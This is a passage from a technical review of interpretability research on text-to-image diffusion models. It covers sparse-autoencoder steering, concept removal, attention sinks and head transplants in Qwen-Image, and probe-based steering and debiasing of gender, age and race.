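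*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of Gemma 2 language models, identifies the words that a feature's direction should promote, then gives the feature two separate scores. The input score is high if the feature fires on those words, and the output score is high if adding the feature makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior are not the best set for steering it.

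In FLUX, whether a feature can steer the image also depends on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime-style feature at layer 18 that worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have produced something related to it. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to its label, because the prompt may not have led earlier layers to produce anything related. Subtracting features could remove only small details.

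A single direction may also not fit some concepts. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, prompted FLUX for hair in five stages from straight to coily and found that the intermediate stages did not lie on a straight line between the endpoints. As they increased the strength of a fixed direction, the picture stayed near the starting point and then jumped to the target. Using a learned curve instead made the changes smoother and raised the score from 0.108 to 0.170 on a CLIP measure of whether the picture changed as described. They didn't test SAE features, but any method that adds increasing amounts of one fixed vector has the same limitation.

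### Removing a concept with SAeUron

To remove a concept, researchers can look for features that are active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) scores each feature by its share of total activation on prompts with the concept minus its share on prompts without it. RIEBench uses the same difference in shares to compare two pictures, but SAeUron averages over many prompts and computes the score separately for each denoising step.

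During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature's activation $f$ whenever it exceeds the feature's average over all the validation prompts:

$$f \rightarrow \gamma\,\mu_c\,f$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the feature's average activation on the unwanted concept and $\gamma$ is negative. With $\gamma = -1$, $\mu_c = 2$ and $f = 3$, the new value is −6. The method therefore subtracts the feature's direction rather than setting the feature to zero. Removing the concept this way doesn't show that the model needs these features to draw it. The same limit applies to the attention heads that Park and colleagues multiplied by −2.

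Cywiński and Deja used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which has 50 styles and 20 objects, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on them. They trained one SAE on the up.1.2 block for styles and another on up.1.1 for objects. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that change the model's weights. "Removed" is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognized the unwanted concept. "Kept" is the percentage in which it still recognized the other styles or objects.

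| Test | SAeUron | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 96.8 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Other styles kept | 98.7 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Objects kept | 98.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Object removed | 84.2 | 86.9 | 92.2 |
| Other objects kept | 90.1 | 96.4 | 55.8 |
| Styles kept | 76.8 | 99.6 | 44.2 |

SAeUron had the best overall balance for styles, but SalUn was better on all three object measures. SAeUron also tuned its settings for each object. An object's features evidently also affect style, even though SAeUron selected only about two features per object.

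The features may have been unusually easy to find, because the SAEs' training prompts named the same styles and objects as the benchmark. SAeUron was less accurate on concepts its SAE had not seen. Xu and colleagues tried a similar method with SAEs trained on ordinary captions, suppressing one feature for each of ten styles. At the best settings that preserved other content, this removed the style in 53.8 percent of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0 percent from Nitro. Suppressing a different style's feature removed it in only 3.5 and 1.2 percent, so the effect was specific to the matching feature.

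Success varied widely between styles and models. The feature for neon lines removed the style in 2.5 percent of SANA-Sprint's pictures but 90 percent of Nitro's. The models and settings differ too much from SAeUron's to attribute the lower averages to the training captions alone.

Cywiński and Deja also searched for five extra tokens that would bring a removed concept back. These tokens barely weakened SAeUron, while the competing methods lost much of their effect. The search that recovered memorized pictures after NeMo's pruning was a broader test, because it could change all the text vectors.

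Detecting an object is only weak evidence that a feature is the right one to suppress, because many features can carry information about that object. In the classification test, the few selected features identified the object well at most denoising steps, but the same number of random features also did much better than guessing.

### Learning the link with CASL

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, learn the link between features and a concept instead of searching for it. They worked with models that generate only faces, churches or dogs, without a text prompt. After training an SAE on the U-Net's middle layer, they learn a map for each concept from the feature activations $z$ to a change in the original activations:

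$$\Delta h = Wz + b$$

Training uses 1,000 pictures and a pair of descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face". The change the map makes to each picture has to match the change in text, as measured by CLIP, while altering the picture as little as possible. The descriptions and CLIP provide the supervision, so nobody has to label features. CASL then selects the features with the largest weights in $W$.

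He et al. score an edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in all the others. For smiling, one CASL feature scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the next-best method. For big noses, the lead was only 1.06 to 1.04. With 32 pictures per attribute and wide variation between them, the smaller differences are weak evidence that CASL is better.

The edit uses the learned map, not the SAE's own decoder direction. Training could attach a smile direction to a feature that fires on faces in general, so a successful edit shows that the map learned to produce smiles, but not that the SAE had found a direction for them.

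CASL also shows that using more features can improve detection of a concept but make editing it less precise. A classifier using the top feature recognized smiles with 67 percent accuracy, and one using the top 16 reached 99 percent. But editing more than one feature made the changes less precise, because the extra features also changed other parts of the face.

Other researchers supervise the SAE itself. *SAEmnesia* (2025) does this to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that separates the activation patterns of different concepts. Supervision should make a named concept easier to find, but researchers have to choose the concepts before training.

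### A second training run finds different features

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, which suggests that they don't simply uncover the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 percent were shared. TopK SAEs were less stable than L1 SAEs, which is a concern for image research because Surkov and colleagues, SAeUron and the FLUX study all used forms of TopK.

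Many of the features found in only one run still had clear meanings, so a sensible label doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a close match in another run about 75 percent of the time. They used a smaller model and compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 percent. Removing features that almost never reappeared affected reconstruction and word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

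The unstable features also lay in similar regions of activation space from run to run. For example, if a concept occupies a plane, two SAEs can learn features that span the same plane but lie along different axes.

New training methods can make sparse features more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more consistent features in Gemma 2, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same for vision and language models after replacing the SAE's encoder with a separate calculation for each activation. Stable features would make results easier to repeat, but researchers would still have to test whether those features control the image.

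The evidence from image generators is indirect, because Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs only once. With contrastive retrieval, all 15 SAEs at layer 14 of SANA-Sprint gave average gains of 25.6 to 33.4 on the scale used above, so useful edits evidently don't require one particular SAE. But the SAEs may not contain the same feature for "red dress", because different directions could produce similar edits.

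### Whether simpler methods work as well

Simple methods can match or beat SAEs at steering. In AxBench, a benchmark for language models that Xu and colleagues discuss, prompting and other simple baselines outperformed the SAE methods. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on image models, a dense direction had a larger average gain than even the best SAE for each model, and computing it takes only a subtraction, with no SAE to train.

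The main argument for the SAE is that one dictionary can serve many edits. The dense direction requires a new picture of the desired result for each edit, while D-Scope needs only a text query once the index is built. Users can also look at the patches behind a feature before they add it.

Changing the prompt is even simpler. On SANA-Sprint, generating a new picture from the target prompt gave a gain of 37.9, more than any single feature, but it raised LPIPS outside the object to 393, compared with 166 for the best SAE. This is a strong argument for steering when the rest of the picture should stay the same, but not for SAEs in particular, because the dense direction had a higher gain and a lower LPIPS than both the new prompt and the best SAE.

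Shabalin and colleagues tested ITDA, a faster alternative to SAEs for finding features, on FLUX. ITDA builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors and can finish in minutes. In an automated test with the Gemini 2.0 Flash model, ITDA and SAE features were about equally easy to interpret, and both were generally easier to interpret than single neurons. When inspected by eye, however, the ITDA features mostly captured colors, textures and regions, while the SAE features captured more concrete objects, such as hats and faces.

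## Qwen-Image: heads that read the prompt but do not decide the object

A sparse feature can detect a red dress without controlling its color, and an attention head can similarly attend to the prompt without having much effect on which object appears. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li and colleagues measured both attention and causal effect in Qwen-Image. They ranked the model's 1,440 heads by how strongly image positions attend to the prompt, then altered the heads in that order to see when the object changed. Altering the heads that attended most to the prompt had surprisingly little effect. Li and colleagues call these heads "causally inert", which is a stronger claim than their experiments support.

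### Five tokens the user never typed

Qwen-Image's chat template begins with a system message containing an instruction to describe the image. The user's prompt comes next, followed by five tokens: an end-of-turn marker, a start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" and two line breaks. Qwen-Image discards the encoder's output for everything before the prompt, so the diffusion transformer receives the output only for the prompt and these five tokens.

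For the prompt "An apple", image positions gave 23 percent of their attention to the five template tokens and only 2 percent to the two prompt tokens, averaged over all heads and denoising steps. The rest went to other image positions. The template tokens are attention sinks, meaning they receive far more attention than their content would explain. In language models, the sink is often the first token, and Stable Diffusion's start token is another example. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing relevant to attend to.

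Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on three sets of prompts. GenEval has 553 short prompts that test objects, counts, colors and positions, while DPG-Bench has long, dense descriptions.

| Prompts | Average number of prompt tokens | Share of image-to-text attention on template tokens | Attention to a template token relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
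| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The 76 percent is a share of image-to-text attention, which makes up only about a quarter of the attention from image positions on these prompts. It also holds only for short prompts. On the longer prompts in DPG-Bench, the prompt as a whole receives more attention than the template, although each template token still receives about seven times as much as a prompt token.

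Two other models with chat templates show the same pattern on GenEval. The template's share was 67 percent in Krea-2-Turbo and 92 percent in FLUX.2. The FLUX.2 share is high largely because that model keeps 33 template tokens alongside about eight prompt tokens. Equal attention to every text token would give the template 80 percent.

### Almost empty on arrival

The template tokens come after the prompt, so the encoder could store a summary of the prompt in them, as CLIP does in its end token. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced one prompt's template tokens with those from another. The object in the image stayed the same, but in Stable Diffusion, swapping the end tokens tended to change what the picture showed.

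They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used this average with 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the normal picture was 0.99, where 1 means identical, and the mean was 0.93. In a few cases the object changed completely, sometimes into a generic portrait of a person. Qwen-Image draws the same kind of portrait when the prompt is empty, so this seems to be its default when the text has too little influence. Stronger guidance brought back most of the missing objects. The template tokens therefore carry some information about the prompt when they enter the diffusion transformer, but very little.

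### Turning an apple into a banana

The main experiment transplants heads from one run into another:

1. Generate pictures from "An apple" and "A banana", and save each head's queries, keys and values from the banana run.
2. Rank the heads by how much attention image positions give to the prompt tokens.
3. Generate the apple again, replacing the queries, keys and values of more and more heads with those saved from the banana run.

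Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen-Image trained to work in two denoising steps and ran it for only one, so they could ignore differences between steps.

When they began with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the apple did not become a banana. The picture drifted toward the default portrait, and the object changed only once they reached the heads that barely attended to the prompt. When they began with those heads instead, about 18 percent of the heads (roughly 260) were enough to produce a banana. Other pairs of prompts gave the same result, as did FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. The evidence in each case is example pictures, without success rates over many prompts.

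The experiment shows that a head's attention to the prompt is a poor guide to whether it can transfer an object. The prompt-reading heads still have an effect, since replacing their activations made the apple disappear. Probably these heads now supplied information about a banana while the others still supplied information about an apple, and neither signal was strong enough, so the model reverted to its default.

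It is also unclear what the successful 18 percent have in common. A head can ignore the prompt because it attends to the template tokens or because it attends almost entirely to the image, and this ranking doesn't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues call the second kind rendering heads, and silencing even a small fraction of them turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches. The heads that produced the banana could include many rendering heads.

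Another problem is that the transplant copies the queries, keys and values of the image tokens as well as the text tokens. Once the banana run has started to form a banana, its image tokens contain part of that picture, so copying them can also copy the partly formed banana. Basu and colleagues' restoration experiments had the same weakness.

The position of the heads supports this concern. Of the first 270 heads in the successful order, 89 are in the first ten of the model's 60 blocks, 96 are in the middle forty and 85 are in the last ten. Li and colleagues transplanted each group separately:

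- **Early heads:** The object changed cleanly.
- **Middle heads:** The object hardly changed.
- **Late heads:** The object changed, but the picture was distorted.

They conclude that the early blocks determine the object, the middle blocks carry it forward and the late blocks refine it. But transplanting heads from the late blocks can replace the object, which shouldn't be possible if those blocks only refine it. This would be explained if the transplant also copies image content.

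To separate the text from the image, Li and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, in which they copied the queries, keys and values of only the prompt tokens, or only the template tokens, over a growing number of blocks. Copying for the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until nearly all the blocks were included, while copying for the template tokens disrupted it much sooner. Neither produced a banana, even when every block was included. The picture moved toward the default portrait instead.

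Disturbing the template tokens can destroy the apple, so the model seems to need suitable template tokens to keep the object. However, template tokens from the banana run are not enough to create a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also carry part of the object's identity.

### From the prompt to the image to the template

If the template tokens start with almost no information about the apple, any they later hold must come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues looked for the source by cutting off the template tokens' attention to either the prompt or the image, starting with the first block and adding one block at a time. The apple stayed largely intact when the tokens could not attend to the prompt. It disappeared when they could not attend to the image in the first two blocks, although cutting off attention in the first block alone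 had little effect.

From this they infer an indirect path. Image tokens take the object from the prompt in the first block, and template tokens take it from the image in the second. Deeper image layers can then read it from the template tokens instead of the prompt.

The masking test supports the step from image to template better than the rest of the path. Blocking the template tokens' attention to the image removes far more of their normal input than blocking their attention to two prompt tokens, so the apple may have disappeared partly because the template tokens' activations became abnormal. Replacing the image tokens they attend to with those from another run would be a fairer test. It is also odd that blocking attention in only two blocks does lasting damage, since the template tokens can attend to the image again from the third block onward.

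The timing is also hard to reconcile with the appendix experiment. If image tokens took the object from the prompt in the first block, copying the banana run's prompt tokens there should have produced a banana, but the image still showed an apple. The apple must have reached the image in another way, perhaps from the prompt tokens in later blocks or from the faint trace in the template tokens. Researchers could test whether the first block is enough by disabling all attention from the image to the prompt in later blocks.

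Studies of FLUX independently support the general idea that nearly empty text tokens can pick up content during generation. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the prompt's words with tokens from an empty prompt before every attention block and kept only the padding that follows the prompt. The pictures had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the original prompt, compared with 0.10 for an entirely empty prompt and 0.33 for a normal run. Keeping only the words also gave 0.33. The padding had therefore gathered content related to the prompt, but the picture could match the prompt without it. SDXL, whose text vectors stay fixed throughout the U-Net, ignored its padding.

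The strongest evidence comes from image editing. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 a reference picture and an instruction such as "draw a chair in this color". They copied the activations of the text tokens into a second run with the same instruction but a different reference. The table shows the percentage of pictures from the second run that showed the color, style or person from the first reference, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7.

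| Text tokens copied | Color | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Padding only | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

Unlike the text-only transplants in Qwen-Image, these transplants added a new property to the picture, so the padding is enough to carry a color or style. Ge and colleagues also blocked each route separately. When text tokens could not attend to the reference, its color was lost in 86 percent of cases and its style in 97 percent. Blocking the direct route from the reference to the new picture removed the color in only 13 percent of cases and the style in 16 percent. A person's identity depended more on the direct route. These results make a path from image to text and back quite plausible, but they concern colors and styles from a reference picture, whereas the claim about Qwen-Image is that template tokens maintain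 an object named in the prompt.

### Removing a fifth of the heads

Li and colleagues also tested the ranking by removing 288 of the 1,440 heads in Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of the model, during the last 80 percent of the denoising steps. The table shows GenEval accuracy in percent and the score from HPSv3, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
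|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Those that attend most to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing the prompt-reading heads lowered the score by only 0.6 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 24.8. This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads the model does not need late in generation. Removing 360 heads this way cut computation in the joint-attention layers by 20 percent and lowered GenEval accuracy by 1.4 points.

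Removing random heads probably did so much harm because a random fifth of all heads includes many rendering heads. The result also complicates the account of the template tokens. Li and colleagues point out that removing the heads that attend most to these tokens did more harm than removing the prompt-reading heads. But it did much less harm than removing random heads. If the template-reading heads were mainly responsible for preserving the object, we might expect their removal to be among the most damaging.

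But the test leaves the first 20 percent of the steps untouched, or ten steps in a 50-step run. Li and colleagues spared these steps because they are more sensitive and determine the object's identity. Both the prompt-reading and template-reading heads could therefore have helped choose the object before they were removed. The result shows only that the prompt-reading heads are mostly dispensable after the object is in place. By Li and colleagues' own account, some heads must read the prompt in the first block, or the object would never reach the image.

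Even late in generation, the prompt readers have some effect. Without the 288 heads, the pictures differed from the originals by an LPIPS distance of 0.29, so details changed even when the objects were still correct. Li and colleagues report accuracy only on GenEval, where the prompts are short. With prompts like those in DPG-Bench, the model must render many more details and most image-to-text attention goes to the prompt, so removing the prompt readers could do more harm.

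### The most-attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa blocked tokens rather than heads. When they blocked the most-attended token, called a sink, in Stable Diffusion 3, the picture changed but matched the prompt as well as before. More than 99.9 percent of the sinks were text tokens, though they leave open whether these were words, padding or special markers. The sinks can't be chat-template tokens like those in Qwen-Image, because Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template.

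The two studies' interventions differ greatly in size, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In Stable Diffusion 3, the most-attended tokens seemed dispensable, but Wu and Summa blocked only one token per head in one layer, or in three layers at once, so the other layers could still read that token. In Qwen-Image, altering all five template tokens, which include the most-attended ones, in several successive blocks can destroy the object.

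Wu and Summa also tried a stronger intervention in Stable Diffusion 3, blocking the same 10 or 50 top tokens in every head of one layer. The pictures then scored lower on HPS-v2, an earlier model of human preference, than when equally many random tokens were blocked. The difference grew from 0.005 to 0.020. The CLIP score still showed no clear change, so a token can be unnecessary for matching the prompt but still affect how good the picture looks.

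Sinks may also be a product of training that a model can learn to do without. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers on captions with fixed section headings. The heading markers and line breaks became sinks, receiving over 20 times as much attention as an average token. A second model included learned gates that scale down the output of attention, which greatly weakened the sinks. On prompts in the training format, it scored 78.3 on DPG-Bench, against 78.6 for the ordinary model. On prompts written freely by users, the gates raised the score from 55.5 to 59.0. Strong sinks evidently aren't essential for following a prompt, at least if the model was trained without them.

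### Using attention to rank components

Earlier work on language models found that attention doesn't reliably rank tokens by importance. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe failures. The experiments on image models also show that the error doesn't always go in the same direction.

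In Qwen-Image, the heads that attended most to text, whether prompt or template, were less important than random ones. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, by a different Li and colleagues, found a slight difference in the opposite direction in Z-Image. Removing the 50 heads that concentrated most on a single token lowered GenEval accuracy from 76.2 to 72.9, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 74.0. In the same paper, removing three prominent sink tokens from FLUX.1 throughout generation lowered accuracy only from 67.1 to 64.8. But in Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise, removing the main sink lowered accuracy from 64.6 to 11.4. That sink is the token for the entire picture at its coarsest scale, so it clearly has a function besides attracting attention.

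A token with a large attention weight can thus be either essential to the model or barely needed. That depends on what the token holds and whether other components can replace it, and neither can be inferred from the weight. Attention contribution partly addresses this by including the value vectors, but it doesn't measure whether another block would compensate for a loss.

Attention can still help in choosing what to test. Park and colleagues used it this way, with head relevance vectors that rank heads separately for each concept. A comparable test for Qwen-Image would rank heads for fruit, colors and materials, remove them from the first denoising step, and compare the results with those from removing random heads in the same blocks.

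## Attributes the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't mention gender or age, but the person in the picture usually appears to be of a particular gender and age. Methods that start from a word are of limited use here, because the prompt has no word for "woman" that researchers could swap for another or whose embedding they could corrupt. They could still make a heatmap for "woman" with a key from outside the prompt, as with the monkey's mouth, but it would only show where the woman is in the picture.

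If the prompt stays the same, only the random starting noise can make one picture show a man and the next a woman. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for noise that makes FLUX.1-dev draw a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor". A direct search often failed, so the method first steers the noise toward the chosen kind of person and then adjusts it until the neutral prompt produces that kind of person. Even this can fail, particularly for underrepresented combinations of demographic group and occupation. The noise can evidently change who is drawn, but the network seems to make some outcomes much easier to reach than others.

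In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues looked for the layers that turn the initial noise into a person with particular attributes when the prompt doesn't specify them.

### Probing every attention layer

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations:

1. Generate pictures from prompts that leave the attribute open, such as "portrait of a person in natural light", and save each layer's activations at every denoising step.
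2. Label the finished pictures with a separate image classifier, for example as "man" or "woman".
3. Average each layer's activations over all image positions, which gives one vector $H$ per picture, layer and step.
4. For each layer and step, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from $H$.

The fitted probe has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and it predicts "woman" when $w \cdot H + b$ is above zero. The layers whose probes predict best are the candidates for where the model determines the attribute. Stable Diffusion rarely draws old people unless the prompt suggests it, so the team added prompts that hint at age, such as "a person with gray hair". These prompts therefore didn't leave age fully open.

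In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes on self-attention layers generally predicted gender better than probes on cross-attention layers, and both kinds did best around the middle block. Accuracy was lower in the early denoising steps than in later ones. The paper plots these accuracies as curves and doesn't list numbers for individual layers. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines cues from different parts of the image, such as a hairstyle and lipstick, into one consistent person.

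### Readable is not the same as decided

A probe shows only that information can be read from a layer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), which probed Stable Diffusion for depth information, notes that high accuracy indicates a correlation, which may be spurious. As with attention maps and the first self-attention layer in causal tracing, a layer may reflect what is already in the half-finished picture, such as a beard that other layers produced. This would also explain why accuracy rises over time, as the picture becomes clearer.

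The gap between cross-attention and self-attention may partly result from where their value vectors come from. For a given prompt, a cross-attention layer always averages the same value vectors, so its output at any one position can differ between an image of a man and an image of a woman only through the attention weights. In self-attention, the values come from the image, so they can differ too. We should therefore expect self-attention outputs to reveal more about the image, regardless of which layer determines the gender.

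Zaleska and colleagues also used probes to argue that a model handles open and explicit prompts differently. For example, they trained probes to tell pictures of men generated from "a photo of a person" apart from pictures generated from "a photo of a man". Guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right in 62 percent of test cases for men and 71 percent for women, and accuracy for the other attributes ranged from 57 percent (sad people) to 89 percent (younger people).

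But the two groups had different prompts, so the probes could have detected just the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found this problem with probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the language model Llama 2. A classifier given only short sequences of words and letters from the conversation did almost as well, scoring 0.92 for gender compared with the probe's 0.94. High accuracy therefore couldn't establish that the model had formed a representation of its user, and the image result has the same weakness.

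### Steering with the probes

Changing the activations is a better test of whether a layer matters. The probe's weight vector provides a direction to add:

$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines which of the two outcomes the method pushes toward. Zaleska and colleagues call the method implicit choice modification (ICM). In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they steered two to four self-attention layers per attribute, nearly all in the mid block or the up block closest to it. They started steering after 15 steps and changed only the guidance pass that uses the prompt.

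They used the method for debiasing, which here means making each gender, age group and racial group appear equally often. For each batch of pictures, they picked the target group at random. If the target was "adult" or "white", they left the pictures alone, because most already fell into those groups. The score is fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the shares of the groups in the pictures and equal shares:

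$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \bar p - p \rVert_2$$

If 90 percent of the people look male and 10 percent female, the differences from equal shares are 0.4 and −0.4, and FD is 0.57. A lower FD is better. Because the targets are random, gender would be balanced if the steering always worked, so FD mostly measures how reliably the steering changes the attribute. The highest possible FD depends on the number of groups: 0.71 for gender (two), 0.82 for age (three) and 0.87 for race (four).

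The team compared the two kinds of attention by steering the same transformer blocks after either the self-attention or the cross-attention layer. They also compared fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weights of one kind of layer. The table gives FD.

| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
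| Steering self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering self-attention worked much better than steering cross-attention, and not just because it was a stronger intervention. For gender, steering cross-attention changed the pictures almost as much but shifted the gender less often. The steered pictures had an CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.856 for self-attention and 0.863 for cross-attention.

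With fine-tuning, however, self-attention was the better choice only for gender, and for age it left the pictures slightly less balanced than no intervention. The advantage of self-attention therefore depends on the method, much as the success of an edit to a language model can depend on how researchers optimize the edit.

Steering results also weaken the argument that open and explicit prompts involve separate mechanisms. For gender, probes trained on open prompts gave an FD of 0.089, and probes trained on prompts that named the gender gave 0.087. If a direction learned from "a photo of a man" can also change gender when the prompt leaves it open, the two cases probably share much of the representation. The probes trained on open prompts did preserve the original pictures better, with a CLIP similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850. The paper's main comparison appears to use the probes trained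 on explicit prompts, since the gender scores match.

### DiffLens and the features behind a gender

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, approached the same problem with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, DiffLens, trains an SAE on the output of the U-Net's mid block and then searches for the features that matter for an attribute. A small classifier $F$ first learns to estimate, for example, the probability that the picture will show a man. DiffLens then gives each feature strength $s_i$ an attribution score:

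$$S_i = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + a(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

The vector $s'$ is a baseline, such as all features at zero. The formula moves all the features gradually from the baseline to their actual strengths and adds up how much of the change in $F$ is due to feature $i$. If a feature goes from 0 to 3 and each unit raises the probability by 0.1, its score is 0.3. DiffLens selects the 30 or so features with the highest scores and strengthens or weakens them during generation.

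The attribution score measures a feature's effect on the classifier, not on the picture, so the selected features still need a steering test. Shi and colleagues ran one on P2, a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt. About 30 percent of its faces looked male. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the original and altered pictures.

| What they changed | FD, gender | Similarity to original |
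|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| Most active SAE features | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Neurons with the highest attribution | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| SAE features with the highest attribution | 0.002 | 0.948 |

Attribution made the biggest difference to balance, while the SAE mainly helped preserve the rest of the picture. Choosing SAE features by activity alone gave a worse balance than not intervening, another case in which being able to detect something was not enough to control it.

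In this model, gender is also spread across several of the selected features. Shi and colleagues found separate features for short hair and for mustaches, and one for a side pose that was linked to both gender and age because it often appeared in pictures of older men. The classifiers that score these pictures can use only such visible cues, since an invented person has no gender or race beyond appearance.

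### The debiasing comparison

Both teams tested their methods on Stable Diffusion with prompts that name an occupation. Zaleska and colleagues took the results for competing methods from the DiffLens paper. Besides DiffLens, the strongest competitors were Latent Direction, which adds a learned vector at the mid block, and a method that fine-tunes the model toward balanced results. The table gives FD and FID. FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real face photographs, and a lower score means the two groups are more alike.

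| Method | FD, gender | FD, age | FD, race | FID, gender | FID, age | FID, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 | 120.1 | 120.1 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 | 114.9 | 116.9 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 | 99.2 | 119.9 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 | 113.8 | 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning toward balance | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 | 161.5 | 161.5 |

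Zaleska and colleagues claim "superior debiasing performance" over existing methods, but in their own table ICM ranks third of four on FD for every attribute, behind a different pair of methods each time. Its strength is consistency, because each of the other three methods does poorly on at least one attribute. Its FD averaged over the three attributes is 0.162, barely ahead of DiffLens at 0.165.

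The image quality results are also mixed. DiffLens has the better FID for gender and age, and ICM has the better FID for race. Some of these differences may reflect who appears in the pictures rather than image quality, since a set with more varied ages may more closely resemble a collection of real faces. For all three attributes, ICM's images match the prompts slightly better than those of every other steering method in the comparison.

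The comparison also can't show whether self-attention is the right place to intervene. DiffLens changes the output of the whole mid block, which combines self-attention, cross-attention and convolutions. Its good results for gender and age support intervening in the middle of the U-Net, but not in any particular kind of layer there.

### Larger models

In SDXL, the team studied the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They chose the 20 of 70 self-attention layers whose probes best recognized Obama, then steered 100 pictures toward him:

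| Layers steered | Pictures showing Obama | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 best | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the best layers clearly has more effect than steering random ones, but steering random layers also changed the pictures less. Steering the random layers more strongly might have produced more pictures of Obama at the same similarity. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 100 pictures showed Obama before steering, so it's unclear how much effect steering the random layers had.

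The evidence for SANA, which keeps self-attention and cross-attention separate, consists of example pictures. In them, steering the six best of its 20 self-attention layers changed the person's gender and disturbed the background less than steering all 20. In FLUX, steering ten selected blocks raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent, or the share of men from 39 to 95 percent. The FLUX result shows that the method also works in a model with joint attention, but not that self-attention is responsible for the change.

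### Cross-attention can still set the outcome

Researchers can control an attribute the prompt leaves open by steering enough cross-attention layers. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) steers every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, using directions computed from prompts with and without the attribute. For gender, it removes any existing signal for either gender from a layer's output, then adds one for a randomly chosen gender. Across eight occupations, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.403 to 0.051 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.381 to 0.075 in SDXL and from 0.473 to 0.097 in SANA.

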